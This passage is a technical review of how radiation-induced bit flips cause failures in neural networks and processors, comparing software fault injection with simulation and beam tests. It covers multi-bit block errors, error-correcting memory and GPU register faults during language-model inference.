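| One network | 100 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 0.17 |
| Three averaged networks | 300 | 1.5 | 17.1 | 0.26 |

The redundant system fails 50% more often. Tripling the bits helps only if the failure rate per flip falls to less than a third. A majority vote among three identical copies should easily achieve that, because the two intact copies outvote the damaged one. Comparing two copies turns most silent failures into detected ones, but doubles the number of flips that stop the system.

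Comparisons between networks need the same correction. ViT-Small's sampled failure rate is only slightly higher than ViT-Tiny's, but it has almost four times as many bits, so it would fail about 4.3 times as often in the same type of memory.

The single-point fault metric is also a percentage, and counting harmless hardware in the total would inflate it. Efody's procedure can leave circuits that don't affect safety out of the sample. Altera's *SEU FIT Report*, a calculation tool for programmable chips, likewise gives a separate figure for the bits that a design uses.

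### Upsets that corrupt several bits

One particle can upset several neighbouring cells. If adjacent cells hold adjacent bits of a 32-bit weight, a double upset hits bit 30 with a probability of 6.5%, because two of the 31 adjacent pairs include that bit, compared with 3.1% for a single upset. Many memories place neighbouring cells in different words, so a double upset flips one bit in each of two weights.

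The raw rate and the failure rate must use the same unit. AMD's real-time rates are per event, and an event may flip several bits, so multiplying them by a failure rate for single flips would underestimate failures if multi-bit events are common.

For conventional software, the single-flip model holds up well. Sangchoolie, Pattabiraman and Karlsson (2020), in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Single and Multiple Bit-Flip Errors*, ran 27 million experiments on 15 programs, with up to 30 flips per run. Only about 2% of the multi-bit campaigns exceeded the matching single-bit campaign's share of silent corruptions by more than five percentage points. In most of those cases, three flips or fewer were enough to reach the highest share.

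This is less reassuring for neural networks. Sangchoolie and colleagues corrupted values in processor registers, where an early flip often crashes the program before later ones can corrupt its output. Corrupted weights seldom crash the program, so their effects can accumulate. If flips act independently and each causes a failure 2.93% of the time, ten flips cause at least one failure 26% of the time.

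Some faults affect far more than ten bits. In the embedded DRAM, Matana Luza and colleagues saw 37 "block errors", which corrupted up to 2,048 addresses at once. They suspect a temporary malfunction in the circuits that read out a column of memory. Block errors made up about 1.5% of all events on the chip. Their rate was 0.58 FIT, compared with 25 FIT for single-bit upsets and 13 FIT for stuck bits.

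The team also tested LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits, with its weights in that memory. They built a software emulator that replays the faults recorded in the beam. The 32-bit version of the network and its other read-only data took up about 6% of the chip, yet 17 of the 37 block errors reached it, and nine reduced its accuracy. A single-bit upset reduced accuracy in one of 50 emulated runs. Combining these results with the raw rates gives:

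| Fault | Events that could matter (FIT) | Share reducing accuracy | Failures (FIT) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-bit upset in the network's data | 1.5 | 1 in 50 | 0.03 |
| Block error anywhere on the chip | 0.58 | 9 in 37 | 0.14 |

Block errors probably cause several times as many failures as single-bit upsets, although one failure in 50 runs is limited evidence. At the 95% upper limit of 10.6%, single-bit upsets would cause about 0.16 FIT, roughly the same rate as block errors. The beam tests on the network also suggest that block errors cause more of the failures. Six completed runs had a changed accuracy, and the team found a block error in four of them when they read the memory back.

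A campaign that injects only single-bit flips would miss most of these failures, even with a narrow confidence interval. The number format still matters, since only three of the 37 block errors reduced the INT8 version's accuracy.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each word. The common type corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two, as Sangchoolie and colleagues note, but it can't reliably handle more, though a stronger type called Chipkill can. The common type would correct nearly all the single-bit upsets behind ViT-Tiny's 0.30 FIT. The remaining failures would come from multi-bit events, whose failure rate can't be measured by injecting only single flips.

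In LeNet-5 without error correction, single-bit upsets and block errors together cause about 0.17 FIT of failures from 2.1 FIT of events, a failure rate of 8%. Matana Luza and colleagues say that error correction would not protect against block errors, because these flip more than one bit per word. If correction removed all the single-bit upsets and none of the block errors, 0.14 FIT of failures would remain from 0.58 FIT of events. The failure rate would triple to 24%, even though there would be fewer failures. In practice, the check bits would also flag some of the damaged words, making some of the remaining failures visible.

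Protection also covers only some parts of a chip. Altera notes that error correction lowers the FIT of a programmable chip's memory blocks, but not that of its flip-flops or of the configuration memory that sets its wiring. *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation* (2023) examines a programmable chip used in cars and data centres. The chip's large amount of SRAM makes it vulnerable to neutrons despite the vendor's repair mechanisms.

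Faults can also start in the logic that computes values. Efody explains that the surrounding gates often mask such a fault within the same clock cycle, but one that survives may enter several storage elements at once. Error correction in memory can't fix this, because the value was already wrong when it was stored. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos put the raw failure rate of logic gates at typically less than a thousandth of that of SRAM cells. Logic faults can still make up a larger share of the remaining faults in a chip with well-protected memory.

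### Faults in a GPU's instructions

Injecting faults into weights and activations through software can't corrupt the instructions and addresses that move those values. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, published in January 2026, covers some of this gap. Its experiments flipped bits in the registers that instructions use on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor while the processor ran six language models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters.

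With one fault per run, an average of 21.7% of runs went wrong, mostly by crashing. If the separate count of 200 silent corruptions covers all six models, silent corruptions occurred in 1.1% of single-fault runs, and about 19 out of 20 runs that went wrong were crashes.

More than 90% of the crashes had an identifiable cause, such as an address outside the permitted memory, a misaligned address or an invalid register number. Integer instructions were the main source of crashes because they calculate addresses. Among the silent corruptions, 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from wrong addresses, for example when the processor wrote a correct value to the wrong place. In one case, a single bit flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷.

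Crashes depend much less on the bit position than silent corruptions do:

| Bit flipped | Runs that crashed (%) | Silent corruptions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 12 | 17 on average | below 1 |
| 16 to 28 | 17 to 33 | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| 30 | 18 to 30 | up to 24 |

The peak at bit 30 matches the results for weights. But protecting bit 30 would prevent few of the crashes, because a flip in any bit of an address can send the program to the wrong location. A failure rate based on corrupted weights may therefore predict wrong answers well but crashes poorly.

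With eight faults per run, 85.6% of runs went wrong. If each fault acted independently, the expected share would be 1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸, or 85.9%. The close match suggests that single-fault experiments can predict the overall effect of several scattered faults on this processor. They would predict the split between crashes and wrong answers less accurately, because a run that crashes can no longer produce a wrong answer.

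The 21.7% is the failure rate for flips sampled from executed instructions, not the chance that a particle striking the GPU will cause a failure. The sampling favors values that many instructions read, whereas radiation is more likely to flip values that stay in a register for a long time. If the registers have error correction, it would also repair many of these flips before an instruction could use them.

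The sampling may also be uneven because the published procedure picks a kernel (one routine launched on the GPU) and then an instruction within it. If every kernel is equally likely to be picked, instructions in short kernels are overrepresented. This might explain why a second estimate, which weights the failure rate of each instruction type by how often it occurs, differs from the direct estimate by up to 29%. The study attributes the difference to dependencies between instructions, but with one fault per run, the weighted average is valid whether or not instructions depend on each other.

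### Comparisons with simulation and beam tests

Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos tested how well software-level injection predicts the behaviour of a complete processor. They simulated ARM processors in enough detail to flip bits in the caches, registers and queues, ran ten conventional programs, and compared the results with those from software-level injection. In 14% of program pairs on one processor and 29% on another, the program that was more vulnerable under one method was less vulnerable under the other.

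One cause is a fault in data that the program does not use again. A bit flip in finished output waiting in a cache corrupts the result, but no software injector can reproduce it. Such faults made up an average of 29%, and as much as 62%, of the faults that the hardware did not stop. They should matter less for a classifier, because its output is only a few numbers.

In a case study, the researchers hardened a program called sha against silent corruption. Its vulnerability fell from 87.4% to 26.3% under software injection but rose from 2.3% to 3.0% in the full simulation, mainly because of crashes. The increase is less certain than the paper suggests. It is only about 1.5 standard errors, because most of the weighted average comes from one large cache that received 2,000 injections for each version of the program. The results do rule out anything like the threefold improvement measured with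 software injection. The hardened program also took 2.1 times as long to run, so even with an unchanged vulnerability it would fail about twice as often per completed run.

Beam tests provide a check on the absolute numbers. Bodmann and colleagues ran eight conventional programs on their two ARM processors under neutrons for at least 100 hours per combination. They then tried to predict the rates of silent corruption from software injection, adding one correction at a time:

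| Average silent corruptions (FIT) | 65 nm processor | 28 nm processor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured in the beam | 58.7 | 51.0 |
| Injection results × variable size × raw rate | 620 | 88.7 |
| Also corrected for how long each variable is in use | 433 | 72.5 |
| Also corrected for how much data fits in the cache | 71.6 | 37.6 |

The simplest estimate was more than ten times too high on the 65-nanometre processor. With both corrections, the averages came within about 20% to 35% of the measurements. The correction for cache size mattered most, because data in the external memory was outside the beam. In many products, that memory also has error correction.

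Estimates for individual programs differed from the beam measurements much more than the averages did. On the 28-nanometre processor, the corrected estimate for one matrix multiplication was 70.3 FIT, but the beam measurement was 1.65 FIT. For a checksum program, the estimate was 0.21 FIT and the beam measurement was 7.02 FIT. Sampling error explains almost none of these gaps, since it was mostly below 5%, with more than 2,000 injections per program.

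The method's estimates of crash rates were wrong by three to six orders of magnitude. In the beam tests, crashes made up 5% of failures on the 65-nanometre processor and 59% on the more complex 28-nanometre one. Bodmann and colleagues attribute most crashes to parts of the chip that user software can't reach.

None of these comparisons used neural networks, whose regular computations may be easier to predict. The LeNet-5 emulator reproduced several failures from the beam, including outputs that became "not a number" and outputs stuck at zero. But it replayed faults recorded in the same kind of chip, so the match is stronger evidence that the emulator handles known faults correctly than that it can predict new ones.

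Some reported gaps between methods may also be exaggerated. A 2013 study by Cho and others found errors of up to a factor of 45 in high-level injection. Schirmeier and colleagues accept that the method may be inaccurate but point out that the study compared percentages over fault populations of very different sizes, which could account for much of the gap.

### The case for software injection

Software injection takes hours and costs little. Bodmann and colleagues estimate that circuit-level simulation takes months, and that field tests take months or years and are very expensive. A beam test also takes only hours but, unlike software injection, needs a finished chip.

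Software injection also lets the experimenter repeat exactly the same flip in the same weight with a different safeguard each time, which radiation doesn't allow. In a beam test, the experimenter usually sees that an output is wrong without knowing which bit caused it. Software injection is therefore better for finding out why flips in bit 30 are dangerous, or whether clipping large activations helps.

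Researchers can measure the sampling error of statistical fault injection exactly by comparing its estimate with the result of an exhaustive campaign, as on ResNet-20. This isn't possible with a beam test, because nobody knows every fault the beam could cause.

The methods work well together because a memory's raw sensitivity depends on the chip, not the program. One beam test can therefore supply it for every network the chip will run. Matana Luza and colleagues recorded the shapes of the faults as well as their rates, so their emulator can inject block errors into a network that has never been tested in a beam. With no faults injected, the emulator processes 1,000 images in about a fifth of a second.
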